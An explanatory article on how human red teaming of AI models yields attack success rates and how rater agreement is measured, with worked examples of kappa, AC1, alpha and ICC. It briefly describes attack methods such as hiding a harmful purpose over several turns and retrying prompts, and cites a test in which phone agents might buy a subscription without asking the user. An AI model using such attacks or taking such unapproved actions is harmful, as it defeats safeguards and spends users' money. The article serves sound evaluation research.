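# Agreement among human raters in AI red teaming, and why results from crowds and language vendors cannot simply be compared

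## How human red teaming produces a success rate

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully, in order to find or measure its failures. By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for staff who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. Computer security borrowed the term for simulated break-ins, and AI developers later adopted it. In human red teaming, a person called the attacker talks to the system and tries to get it to produce, say, hate speech or advice on committing a crime. A rater, who is sometimes also the attacker, reads the transcript and decides whether the attempt succeeded. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Developers and researchers quote it as evidence that one model is safer than another or that a fix has worked.

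Raters often disagree, and attackers vary in skill, patience and language. A developer might buy its English testing from a crowd platform (an online marketplace where many loosely supervised workers do small paid tasks) and its Korean testing from a language service provider, or "language vendor" (a company that sells translation and localisation, and often multilingual annotation or testing). The two success rates can differ even if the model behaves identically in both languages. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that an observed harm rate depends on the model, how testers probe it, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling, and that a change in any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

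### From a harm policy to a published rate

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on interviews with 26 practitioners and participants and observations of three public events. It reports that most red-teaming exercises on generative AI have four steps: organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the results. Explaining a success rate requires a finer breakdown, because the last step includes several of the decisions that affect the rate.

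Producing a success rate starts with a harm policy, which defines what counts as a harmful response. A transcript only shows what the model did, so someone has to define what makes it a failure. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's in-house red team found this takes a detailed policy covering a wide range of scenarios. For example, a model might answer a forbidden question with confident instructions that would never work. A practitioner described almost exactly this case in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of people who build and use red-teaming datasets. If the policy doesn't cover such a response, each rater decides alone whether it is a failure.

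The organisers next tell the attackers which harms to pursue, by what methods and for how long. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in how specific these instructions should be. Specific instructions push attackers towards the problems the organisers already had in mind, while vague ones can yield findings with little bearing on real use. In one exercise, attackers short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to provoke, so a success rate from that exercise would mostly describe that harm.

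The attackers then make their attempts, each of which is one conversation in pursuit of one harmful goal. Models answer with some randomness, so a prompt that fails once may work when tried again. The length of the conversation also matters, because a model that refuses a blunt request may comply over several turns in which the attacker hides the purpose.

Red teaming may involve translation when the attackers, the model's users and the raters do not all share a language. Someone may translate English prompts before the test, or translate the transcripts afterwards for raters who cannot read the originals. Neither is needed when attackers write in their own language for raters who also speak it. Translating a prompt can change how the model responds. One of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had asked a model the same innocent question, about phone use and eyesight,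 in English and Chinese. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese answer dismissed the concern. Another practitioner noted that a phrase that sounds natural in English can sound odd in Korean, so even a faithful translation may give the rater something different to judge.

The raters then give their verdicts, usually harmful or not harmful, but sometimes a grade on a scale. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true criterion for success, an "oracle" that nobody can consult directly, from the judge who stands in for it. The published success rate is calculated from the judge's decisions, but it is meant to estimate the rate the oracle would give.

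When several raters judge the same transcript, their verdicts must then be combined, and the success rate depends on the rule used. In a hypothetical test of 100 attempts with three raters each, all three see harm in 20 attempts, exactly two see it in 10, and exactly one sees it in 15. The same verdicts give a success rate of 20% if the rule requires unanimity, 30% if it requires a majority, and 45% if a single vote is enough.

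Attackers also often try the same goal many times, and the analyst may count the goal as met if any try worked. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if each try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and 392 tries, that is 98%. The number 392 comes from a real comparison, in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own automated method of getting past a model's safeguards and 31% for a rival. Their method had 392 responses per goal to choose from, while the rival had one. Comparisons between human attackers with unequal numbers of tries would have the same problem.

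The final step is publishing the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that such rates usually give the share of attack *goals* met, although the name suggests a share of attacks. They also found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave its computation out of the accompanying code. Without its denominator and the rules for combining results, a published rate is hard to interpret and even harder to compare with another.

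### Who does each step

The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues is the fullest early account of who does red teaming. It covers the first wave, with six exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude, and 104 research papers. It sorts the teams into handpicked experts, crowds, and language models that attack themselves. Crowd attackers worked through a restricted interface and spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and those recruited at live events did only one. Experts had looser limits and sometimes got versions of the model without its safety guardrails. In two of the exercises, red teaming reportedly went on for six or seven months before release.

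That list includes no language vendors, so the vendor column below is inferred from the services such companies sell, without a documented case to support it. The other two columns simplify arrangements that vary a good deal.

| Step | Crowd platform | Language vendor (inferred) | In-house or expert team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm policy | The client, or each worker's own judgement | The client | The team with the company's policy staff |
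| Brief | The client's researchers | The client, then the vendor's project managers | The team itself |
| Attempts | Platform workers or event attendees | Contractors who speak the language | Employees and invited specialists |
| Translation | Seldom arises, as most datasets are in English | The vendor's translators | Colleagues or outside speakers |
| Ratings | The attackers, other workers or software | The vendor's annotators | The team, with subject experts for technical content |
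| Combining rules | The client | The client or the vendor | The team |
| Publication | The client | The client | The company, often with no rate |

Red teaming exercises differ in how precisely they define harm. Singh and colleagues note that the organisers of Anthropic's 2022 crowd exercise invited workers to rely on their own judgement of what was harmful, so in effect each worker applied their own policy. Microsoft's team, by contrast, defines harm categories with the company's Office of Responsible AI, and passes material on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons to specialists when neither the team nor a language model can judge it.

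*Reality Check* (2025) treats public red teaming as a complement to expert work, because people untrained in attacks may find failures that experts would not think to look for, including cultural and linguistic ones. In their survey, Feffer and colleagues were more critical of disclosure. They found no reporting standard. Half of the six exercises released examples of the harmful behaviour, and one released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Organisers usually disclosed costs such as hourly pay for crowds but not for experts. The survey ends with questions for future organisers, including whether anyone could reconstruct or reproduce the activity.

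### One confirmed failure, or a frequency

Whether that question matters depends on what the organiser wants. One confirmed case is enough to show that a failure exists. If a crowd worker gets a model to reveal someone's private data, the developer has something to fix, even if a vendor's team tried the same thing and failed. But if the organiser wants to measure how often failures occur, every step that produces the rate matters, because the rate is only meaningful when compared with other rates.

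Many practitioners want only to show that a harmful response is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues, whose argument is about measurement, say that much red teaming neither can nor should produce measurements. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a single harmful response doesn't show how likely the prompt is to work again, why it worked, or whether the response is harmful under a careful policy. Microsoft's red team nevertheless looks for new kinds of harm and leaves benchmarking on standard datasets to partner teams. One practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed said of judging generative models that "it's not always reducible down to a numeric quantity". Another told them that red teaming has to serve as an evaluation anyway because there are no better ones, which is probably how exercises designed for discovery end up producing a percentage.

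Kaur quantifies the difference between finding an output and failing to find it. If a test of whether a model can produce a certain output wrongly reports success with probability ε, a reported success multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by 1/ε. That factor is 20 if the false-alarm rate is 5% and 100 if it is 1%. Even an existence proof therefore depends on the rater, because a careless rater raises ε. A search that finds nothing barely changes those odds when the output is rare.

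If a tester runs 520 prompts and sees no failures, the odds that the true failure rate is *p* rather than half of *p* are multiplied by ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2))^520. For a *p* of one in a thousand, that factor is 0.77, so the result barely favors the lower rate. For a *p* of one in a hundred, it is about 0.07, so the odds fall roughly fourteenfold. The calculation assumes that the trials are close to independent, which may not be true when attackers copy each other's tricks.

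Kaur also warns that a high success rate is not a sign of a good test. If a team breaks both safe and unsafe models nine times in ten, its client cannot use that rate to tell them apart.

### Reliability, reproducibility and validity

People may distrust a success rate because they doubt its reliability, reproducibility or validity. These are easily confused, but each can fail while the other two hold. Reliability here means that raters who judge the same transcripts independently give the same verdicts (inter-rater reliability), which statisticians measure with agreement coefficients. Reproducibility means that another team would get the same result. Validity means that the rate measures the harm it is meant to measure.

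Poor agreement between raters, or low reliability, does not by itself make a success rate wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 transcripts, 300 are truly harmful. Each rater misses 60 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 60 of the harmless ones, and no two raters make a mistake on the same transcript. Any two raters will then disagree on 240 transcripts, which is poor. Yet every rater reports the correct rate of 30%, because the two kinds of error cancel. A second team with raters of the same kind would report it too. In practice, raters tend to lean one way, so one can't count on the errors cancelling.

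Two red teams could apply the same policy, with raters who agree, correctly, on every transcript, and still be unable to reproduce each other's success rates. Suppose one team's attackers have 40 minutes each and succeed in 5% of attempts, while the other's have six months and succeed in 40%. Both figures accurately describe what those attackers achieved.

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the problem of validity with a test that counts a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". Raters would agree perfectly, and any team that ran the same test would get much the same rate, but the rate would have nothing to do with safety. Real cases are less extreme but not rare. They also reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues, in which models had "failed" on between 31% and 52% of the prompts without any attack technique. Some of the prompts were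 ordinary questions about dating apps or subscription websites. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were harmless. A success rate based on those prompts would not be valid even if the raters agreed.

### How practitioners make the data now

The best recent evidence on everyday practice is the interview study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues. They approached 76 people who had worked on red-teaming datasets, and 22 agreed to be interviewed, of whom twelve had created datasets and ten had reused them. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the study is much more informative about research datasets than about what developers commission from crowds or vendors.

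Twenty of the 22 took the existence-proof view, treating red teaming as a search for failures in a vast space of possible prompts. Yet the measures used with this view were the attack success rate and the coverage and diversity of the prompts. Only two treated the task as classification against labels fixed in advance, where a rate has the clearest meaning. Nineteen worked with single messages rather than longer conversations.

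Most harm policies in this sample were borrowed. Participants who reused a dataset adopted its categories, and those who started from scratch usually picked from existing taxonomies. One participant removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them, and another kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Several could not say what counted as a success, such as whether a model violates copyright by reciting the lyrics of a pop song. One researcher was unsure whether prompts about cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one he worked in. Some responses opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content.

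Most participants trusted human judgement more than software, but only eight reported any human evaluation or inspection of results. Scale is one reason, as a participant who had run a competition with more than two million interactions explained. The raters were typically students or colleagues, and most participants named no criterion for choosing them, so it is hard to guess how often different raters would have reached the same verdicts. Only one participant saw a real drawback in his choice of raters. He had hired them through the crowd platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and suspected that anonymous workers might rush to collect their pay.

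## How agreement between raters is calculated

Suppose two raters independently judge the same 100 transcripts from a fairly safe model. They agree that 90 are safe and 2 are harmful. Of the other 8, only rater A calls 4 harmful, and only rater B calls the remaining 4 harmful. Percent agreement, the simplest measure of inter-rater reliability, is the share of transcripts on which the verdicts match, here 92%. With three or more raters, it is the share of rater pairs whose verdicts match. If two of three raters call a transcript harmful and the third calls it safe, one of the three pairs matches.

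Percent agreement doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance. In their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio explain why this makes percentages hard to compare across studies. Two people who choose at random between two labels will match half the time on average, but with three labels they will match only a third of the time. Chance agreement also rises when most items belong under one label. If 95% do, two people who assign the two labels at random in those proportions, without reading the items, will match 90.5% of the time on average.

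Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement they would expect by chance. If *A* is the observed agreement and *E* the chance agreement, the usual coefficient is

(*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved, and the bottom is the most they could have achieved. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. Nobody can observe *E*, the agreement expected by chance, so each coefficient relies on a model of how raters would behave if they were guessing. Different models can give very different results for the same verdicts.

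### Cohen's kappa and the effect of rare harms

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in *A coefficient of agreement for nominal scales* (1960). His model of chance is a pair of raters who ignore the items but keep their own habits. If rater A calls a share *a* of the transcripts harmful and rater B a share *b*, they would match by chance at the rate

*E* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

In the example, each rater calls 6 transcripts in 100 harmful, so *E* is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Cohen's formula is for exactly two raters who both judge every transcript, using labels that have no order.

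Now suppose the same two raters judge 100 transcripts from a much less safe model. They agree that 46 are safe and 46 are harmful, and they disagree on 8, as before. Agreement is again 92%, but each rater now calls half the transcripts harmful, so *E* is only 0.5 and kappa is 0.84.

So when a developer makes a model safer, kappa can fall steeply even though the raters agree as often as they did before. A vendor that tested the old model would appear to have much better raters than a vendor that tested the new one. Kappas from different models or vendors are not directly comparable unless the shares of harmful transcripts are similar.

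Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, worked out how strong this effect is. He assumed that each rater is as good at recognising harmful items as harmless ones, and that the raters make their mistakes independently. If both raters judge correctly with probability *c*, and a share *h* of the items is truly harmful, his result becomes

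κ = (2*c* − 1)² *h*(1 − *h*) / [(2*c* − 1)² *h*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *A*)/2]

where *A* is *c*² + (1 − *c*)² and doesn't depend on *h* at all. The table applies the formula to two raters who are each right 95% of the time.

| Truly harmful transcripts | Percent agreement | Kappa | If one rater sees harm, chance that the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 91% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 66% |
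| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 19% |

The raters are equally careful in every row. Still, the last column shows that the fall in kappa is more than a quirk of arithmetic. When harm is rare, most of the transcripts that a rater flags are false alarms, and a colleague will confirm few of them. That matters to a developer who has to decide which reported failures to fix. (If raters are better at spotting harmless responses than harmful ones, as Gwet acknowledges, percent agreement also changes with the share of harmful items.)

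Oddly, Cohen's kappa can also rise when one rater is stricter than the other. If all 8 splits in the safer set went the same way, rater A would call 10 transcripts harmful and rater B only 2. Agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would rise slightly, to 0.31, because raters who use the labels at such different rates match less often by chance. William Scott's pi, an older coefficient from 1955, avoids this by using the average of the two raters' rates for both of them. It stays at 0.29 however the splits fall. Artstein and Poesio show that pi can never exceed kappa and that the two are equal when both raters use the labels equally often. Pi seems the better choice when the concern is that some raters are more severe than others.

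### The dispute over AC1

Gwet thought that Cohen and Scott had misjudged chance. Their formulas treat every verdict as a possible guess, whereas in his view raters guess only on the items they are unsure about. His own coefficient, AC1, estimates how often two raters agree while at least one of them is guessing. A guess between two labels matches the other rater's verdict half the time, so *E* should be half the probability that someone guessed. That probability is unobservable, and Gwet approximated it by 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of items that the raters call harmful. This equals 1 when the verdicts are evenly divided, as they would be if everyone flipped coins, and approaches 0 as they become one-sided. Hence

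*E* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For the safer model, *p* is 0.06 and *E* is about 0.113, so AC1 is about 0.91. For the less safe model, *E* is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.84, the same as kappa. AC1 would stay between 0.81 and 0.89 in the four rows of the table above. AC1 can be used with two or more raters and when some ratings are missing. A weighted version, AC2, handles ordered grades.

To show what is wrong with the older coefficients, Gwet gave an example with 125 patients. Two raters agreed that 118 of them had a trait, disagreed about 7, and never agreed that a patient lacked it. Agreement was 94.4%, yet Scott's pi was −0.03. Gwet considered this absurd, and AC1 for the same data is about 0.94. But a coefficient near zero could equally be seen as a fair description of how well the raters recognised the rare category, since they reported seven cases of it between them and did not agree on any.

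Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to the formula for AC1. Its term for chance agreement, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the probability that two unrelated raters *disagree* if each calls a share *p* of the items harmful. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which Vach and Gerke find counterintuitive. As a result, AC1 can be high even when the raters' verdicts are unrelated. In the example of the safer model, suppose that both raters flagged 6% of the transcripts at random without reading them. They would agree about 89% of the time. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be 0.87, only slightly below the 0.91 for the raters who read the transcripts. Vach and Gerke also construct a case in which two raters agree as little as possible given how often each flags items, and AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

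Gwet also claimed that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that he measured bias as distance from a "true" reliability that he had defined with his own model of guessing, so it is no surprise that his coefficient came closest. They leave open whether AC1 could be useful in its own right, with its own scale of interpretation. Simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues, cited in *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026), provide some evidence in favour of AC1, which often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

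Kappa and Gwet's coefficient reflect a disagreement about what reliability means. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues, who held that high reliability is very difficult to achieve in a very homogeneous population. On their view, a low kappa for a very safe model is correct, because the raters have had little opportunity to show that they can tell harmful responses from harmless ones. Gwet wanted a coefficient that reflects how carefully people rate, regardless of the items. Both aims are reasonable, but no formula can achieve both from the same four counts.

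Researchers now often report several coefficients. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described in social media comments, had two annotators check the output of a software pipeline, and they found most of it correct. The study reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1. Kappa was exactly 0 in some subsets where one annotator had given every item the same label. This is bound to happen, because when one rater's labels never vary, the agreement expected by chance equals the observed agreement, whatever the other rater does. The study relies on the other two measures to conclude that the annotators were consistently reliable. But an annotator who clicked "correct" every time without reading would have produced the same figures, so the data can't show whether the annotators were reliable.

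Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to pick the most flattering one. They recommend reporting it with the percent agreement, the share of items given each label, and at least one alternative coefficient. They also recommend examining agreement on positive and negative items separately. For the safer model, when one rater calls a transcript safe, there is a 96% chance that the other agrees, but when one calls it harmful, the chance is only 33%. The second figure may be the most useful one in red teaming. With two raters and a yes-or-no verdict, the simplest remedy is to publish the four counts (here 90, 2, 4 and 4) so that readers can calculate any coefficient they prefer.

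### Grades, larger teams and missing ratings

Many harm policies use severity grades, where a difference of one grade is less serious than a difference of three. Cohen's *Weighted kappa* (1968) gives partial credit for ratings that are close, in both the observed and the chance agreement. With *g* grades, a pair of ratings *d* grades apart gets a credit of 1 − *d*/(*g* − 1) under linear weights and 1 − (*d*/(*g* − 1))² under quadratic weights. Weighted kappa is also limited to two raters who both rate every item.

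The choice of weights can affect a weighted kappa as much as the ratings do. Suppose two raters use four grades equally often, give the same grade to 60 of 100 transcripts, and differ by one grade on the other 40. Ordinary kappa is 0.47. Linear weights raise it to 0.68 and quadratic weights to 0.84, so a weighted kappa means little to readers who don't know which weights were used.

For more than two raters, Joseph Fleiss proposed a coefficient in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (1971). If *m* people rate a transcript and *n*ⱼ of them choose label *j*, the agreement on that transcript is

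Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / [*m*(*m* − 1)]

which is the share of matching pairs. *A* is the average over all transcripts. *E* is Σ *p*ⱼ², where *p*ⱼ is the share of all verdicts that went to label *j*. Chance therefore means that everyone guesses at the same pooled rates, as in Scott's pi, and Artstein and Poesio point out that Fleiss' kappa is really an extension of pi despite its name. The formula needs only the counts, so different people can rate different transcripts. This suits a crowd platform, where few workers see the whole set. But each transcript must have the same number of ratings.

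Crowd data often break that rule, because workers leave or skip items. The usual fix is to drop every transcript with an incomplete set of ratings. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) simulated sets of 100 items and deleted half of the ratings at random. With the incomplete items dropped, Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20% in all three scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha, which can use any item that has at least two ratings, was off by less than 1%. But these deletions were random. If raters tend to skip the transcripts they find most upsetting, the remaining ratings are not a fair sample, and alpha will not correct for that.

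Alpha comes from Klaus Krippendorff, who developed it for the analysis of media content. He started from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. The analyst chooses how to measure distance. For unordered labels, it is 0 if the two ratings match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference. Alpha therefore works for any number of raters and any scale.

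When there are two raters, unordered labels and no missing ratings, alpha is Scott's pi with a small upward correction that shrinks as the number of items grows. This follows from the formula in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures for language data, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa under these conditions, which is not quite right. For the set of 100 transcripts in which one rater was much stricter, Cohen's kappa was 0.31, while pi and alpha were both 0.29.

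A transcript may also break several rules at once. If raters tick every category that applies, the analyst has to decide whether they agree when they both leave a box empty. Menzner and Leidner warn that counting this as agreement can inflate the result. Suppose two raters consider two harm categories and agree on one, so agreement is 50%. If the policy had 18 more categories that neither rater ever used, agreement would be 95%, though the raters would be no better at recognising harm. Menzner and Leidner's formulas imply that the unused categories would raise AC1 but leave a kappa with pooled rates unchanged. Empty boxes can still be informative if raters have checked each one, as when an engineer certifies that an aircraft has none of the listed defects.

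### Scores, and why averaging raters helps

When raters give numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between items. It has no model of guessing. Shrout and Fleiss set out the main versions in 1979, and James describes when to use each:

- ICC(1,1) is for designs in which each item has its own random set of raters.
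- ICC(2,1) is for raters who all score the same items and stand for a larger population of possible raters.
- ICC(3,1) is for raters who all score the same items and are the only ones of interest.

If *T* is the variance between transcripts, *R* the variance between the raters' average scores and *N* the remaining noise, ICC(2,1) is *T* / (*T* + *R* + *N*). ICC(3,1) leaves out *R*, so it measures how consistently raters order the transcripts, even if some raters score everything higher. With *T* at 1 and both *R* and *N* at 0.5, ICC(2,1) is 0.50 and ICC(3,1) is 0.67. ICC(2,1) is the relevant measure for red teaming because a success rate depends on each rater's threshold for success. It also depends on how much the transcripts differ. If they were more alike, so that *T* was only 0.25, the same raters would have an ICC(2,1) of 0.20.

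These figures describe a single rater, but organisers usually combine several. Averaging helps because errors that point in different directions partly cancel, while the real differences between transcripts remain. With *k* raters whose errors are independent, the noise variance in their average is 1/*k* of what it was. If the reliability of one rater is *r*, the reliability of the average is then

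*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, estimates the reliability of several raters' average score from the reliability of a single rater. A single-rater reliability of 0.35 becomes about 0.62 (1.05/1.70) with three raters and about 0.73 (1.75/2.40) with five. Each additional rater raises reliability by less, and reaching 0.80 would take eight raters.

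For yes-or-no verdicts, the average is the share of raters who saw harm. Turning that share into a majority verdict loses some information, and the formula is then only a rough guide. The formula also depends heavily on the raters' errors being independent. If all the raters misread the same slang or share a prejudice about what counts as offensive, adding more of them will not help.

An author who reports reliability therefore has to state whether the figure is for one rater or for an average, since either 0.35 or 0.73 could be correct for the same five people. The second number in the ICC's notation shows which is meant, so ICC(1,*k*) is the reliability of an average of *k* ratings. James also cites the "*k*-rater reliability" of Wong and Paritosh (2022), a general framework for reporting the agreement of combined ratings.

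| Coefficient | What counts as chance | Raters | Scale | Missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Nothing | Two, or more in pairs | Labels | Only complete pairs count |
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater guesses at their own rates | Two | Unordered labels | Not allowed |
| Weighted kappa | As in Cohen's kappa, with credit for near misses | Two | Ordered grades | Not allowed |
| Fleiss' kappa | All raters guess at the same pooled rates | Two or more | Unordered labels | Every item needs the same number of ratings |
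| Krippendorff's alpha | Random pairing of all the ratings | Two or more | Any | Allowed if an item has two ratings |
| Gwet's AC1 | Coin flips on uncertain items only | Two or more | Unordered labels (AC2 for grades) | Allowed |
| Intraclass correlation | No model of guessing | Two or more | Numerical scores | Allowed |

AI developers use different coefficients. Scale, a company that sells annotated data, notes that Google has used Krippendorff's alpha to assess datasets, while Meta has used Gwet's coefficient to evaluate models. James also cites Klie and colleagues (2024), who studied 591 language datasets and found that many papers report a kappa-type coefficient without considering how unbalanced the labels are or how few items were used to calculate it.

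### What "moderate" and "substantial" mean

Researchers often describe a coefficient in words, and most use the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977). On this scale, a kappa of up to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary but thought them a useful guide, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

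Other fields use different thresholds. Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as an accepted threshold in computational linguistics, so a "substantial" kappa of 0.65 would be too low. For the ICC, James reports that medical and psychological researchers often want more than 0.75 before they call reliability strong.

The Landis and Koch labels are also misleading when the share of harmful items varies. The two raters who were each right 95% of the time would have "almost perfect" agreement on a set in which half the transcripts are harmful, but "slight" agreement on one in which 1% are. The label can also change with the choice of coefficient. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* reports that one rater and a senior colleague agreed on 91.2% of 1,170 decisions. Their kappa was 0.63, which is "substantial", and their AC1 was 0.885, which would be "almost perfect".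 Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa for reasons unrelated to the quality of the rating.

James cites a proposal by Wong and colleagues (2021) to replace fixed cut-offs with benchmarks from replications of the same task. These benchmarks make more sense for red teaming, because a kappa of 0.5 might be excellent when raters judge subtle insults but worrying when they judge whether a model gave out a credit card number.

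### Confidence intervals

A coefficient calculated from 100 transcripts would be different if the organiser had picked another 100. The most practical way to estimate by how much is the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. In the version that Zapf and colleagues recommend, the analyst draws 100 transcripts at random from the original 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn transcript keeps all its ratings. The analyst recalculates the whole coefficient, including the chance term, and repeats the process 1,000 times. The 25th lowest and 25th highest results are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

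A bootstrap should keep each transcript's ratings together, because the coefficient measures how similar they are. Krippendorff's own bootstrap for alpha separates them and also holds the expected disagreement fixed. When Zapf and colleagues tried it in simulations with 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. The standard formula for an interval around Fleiss' kappa also performed badly, even with 1,000 items. When they resampled whole items instead, the intervals for both coefficients contained the true value close to 95% of the time, and closer with 200 items than with 50. However, none of their simulated categories had a probability below 10%, so the method may be less reliable when harmful responses are very rare.

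Kappa is less precise when harmful transcripts are rare. The safer model's kappa of 0.29 depends heavily on the two transcripts that both raters called harmful. About 13% of the resamples contain neither of them, which makes kappa zero or negative, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.65. For the less safe model, with the same number of transcripts and the same 8 disagreements, the interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.94. An organiser who wants a useful kappa for a safe model needs far more transcripts, or a sample that deliberately includes more that are likely to be harmful, though such a sample also changes kappa.

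A confidence interval computed by resampling transcripts reflects only the chance variation in which transcripts were chosen. If a few attackers each wrote dozens of transcripts, the analyst should resample attackers, keeping each attacker's transcripts together, because one person's attempts tend to be similar. The raters also stay the same in every resample, so the interval doesn't reflect how much agreement could change with different raters.

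## How much safety raters agree, and why they disagree

Anthropic's 2022 crowd exercise included an early attempt to measure how much people agree on whether an attack succeeded. After each conversation, attackers rated their success at making the model say something bad, from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). They reported success about 35% of the time. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) explain in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that such self-ratings are subjective and can vary with the attacker's background and the type of attack. They therefore drew a random sample of 1,000 attacks. Half were on a model steered towards good behaviour only by a prompt, and half were on a model of the same size that Anthropic had trained with human feedback. Three freelancers from Upwork then rated each transcript on the same scale the attackers had used.

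Fleiss' kappa among the four raters (the attacker and three reviewers) was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the rating scale to two labels, counting a 3 or 4 as a success. Leaving out the attacker as well raised it to 0.55, the highest value they found. The researchers described the results as "poor to fair" agreement, although 0.49 and 0.55 would both be "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

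The rise from 0.32 to 0.49 comes partly from how Fleiss' kappa is calculated. It ignores the order of the grades, so a 3 and a 4 count as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 4. The further rise to 0.55 suggests that attackers judged their work differently from the people who reviewed it. Four raters form six pairs, and the attacker is in three of them. If everyone called a similar share of attacks successful, the average kappa between an attacker and a reviewer must have been about 0.43 for the overall figure to be 0.49.

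If the reviewers also saw success in 35% of the transcripts, a kappa of 0.55 means that two of them would give different verdicts on about one transcript in five. Averaging all three reviewers' ratings would raise the reliability to about 0.79, by the Spearman-Brown formula. However, reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it if they found it upsetting. This sensibly protected them, but it may have left the worst transcripts to the people who were least upset by them.

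### Later measurements

Two raters reached much higher agreement in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents that operate a smartphone for their user. The test stopped each interaction at a moment when the next action mattered for safety. For example, if the user has asked for a song and the screen offers a paid subscription, the safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscription button. A third label covers agents that do nothing useful, such as leaving the page. The raters worked in product operations and knew mobile apps well. They didn't see which model had produced each action, how software had scored it, or what the other rater thought.

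The raters agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative actions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, and on 85.0% of 40 borderline ones, with a kappa of 0.75. The 95% interval for the borderline kappa runs from 0.57 to 0.91, so 40 items are too few to show whether those cases were harder. On the representative set, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 37%, so the raters must have used the three labels fairly evenly, which tends to raise kappa.

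*Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes some kappas that readers could easily mistake for agreement between people. The annotators were three language models. Pairs of these models reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.82 on whether a response was a refusal, but only 0.08 to 0.25 on a score for how well a model had restated the intent behind a request. Two people also labelled 400 records, and a third settled their disagreements. The published figures show only how well the automated labels matched this human consensus, not how often the first two people agreed.

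At the other extreme, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) reports an average inter-rater reliability of 0.25. Its 630 raters, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, judged the harm in about 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. But they rated both how harmful they found each image and how harmful other people might find it, and two people can answer the first question differently without either being wrong.

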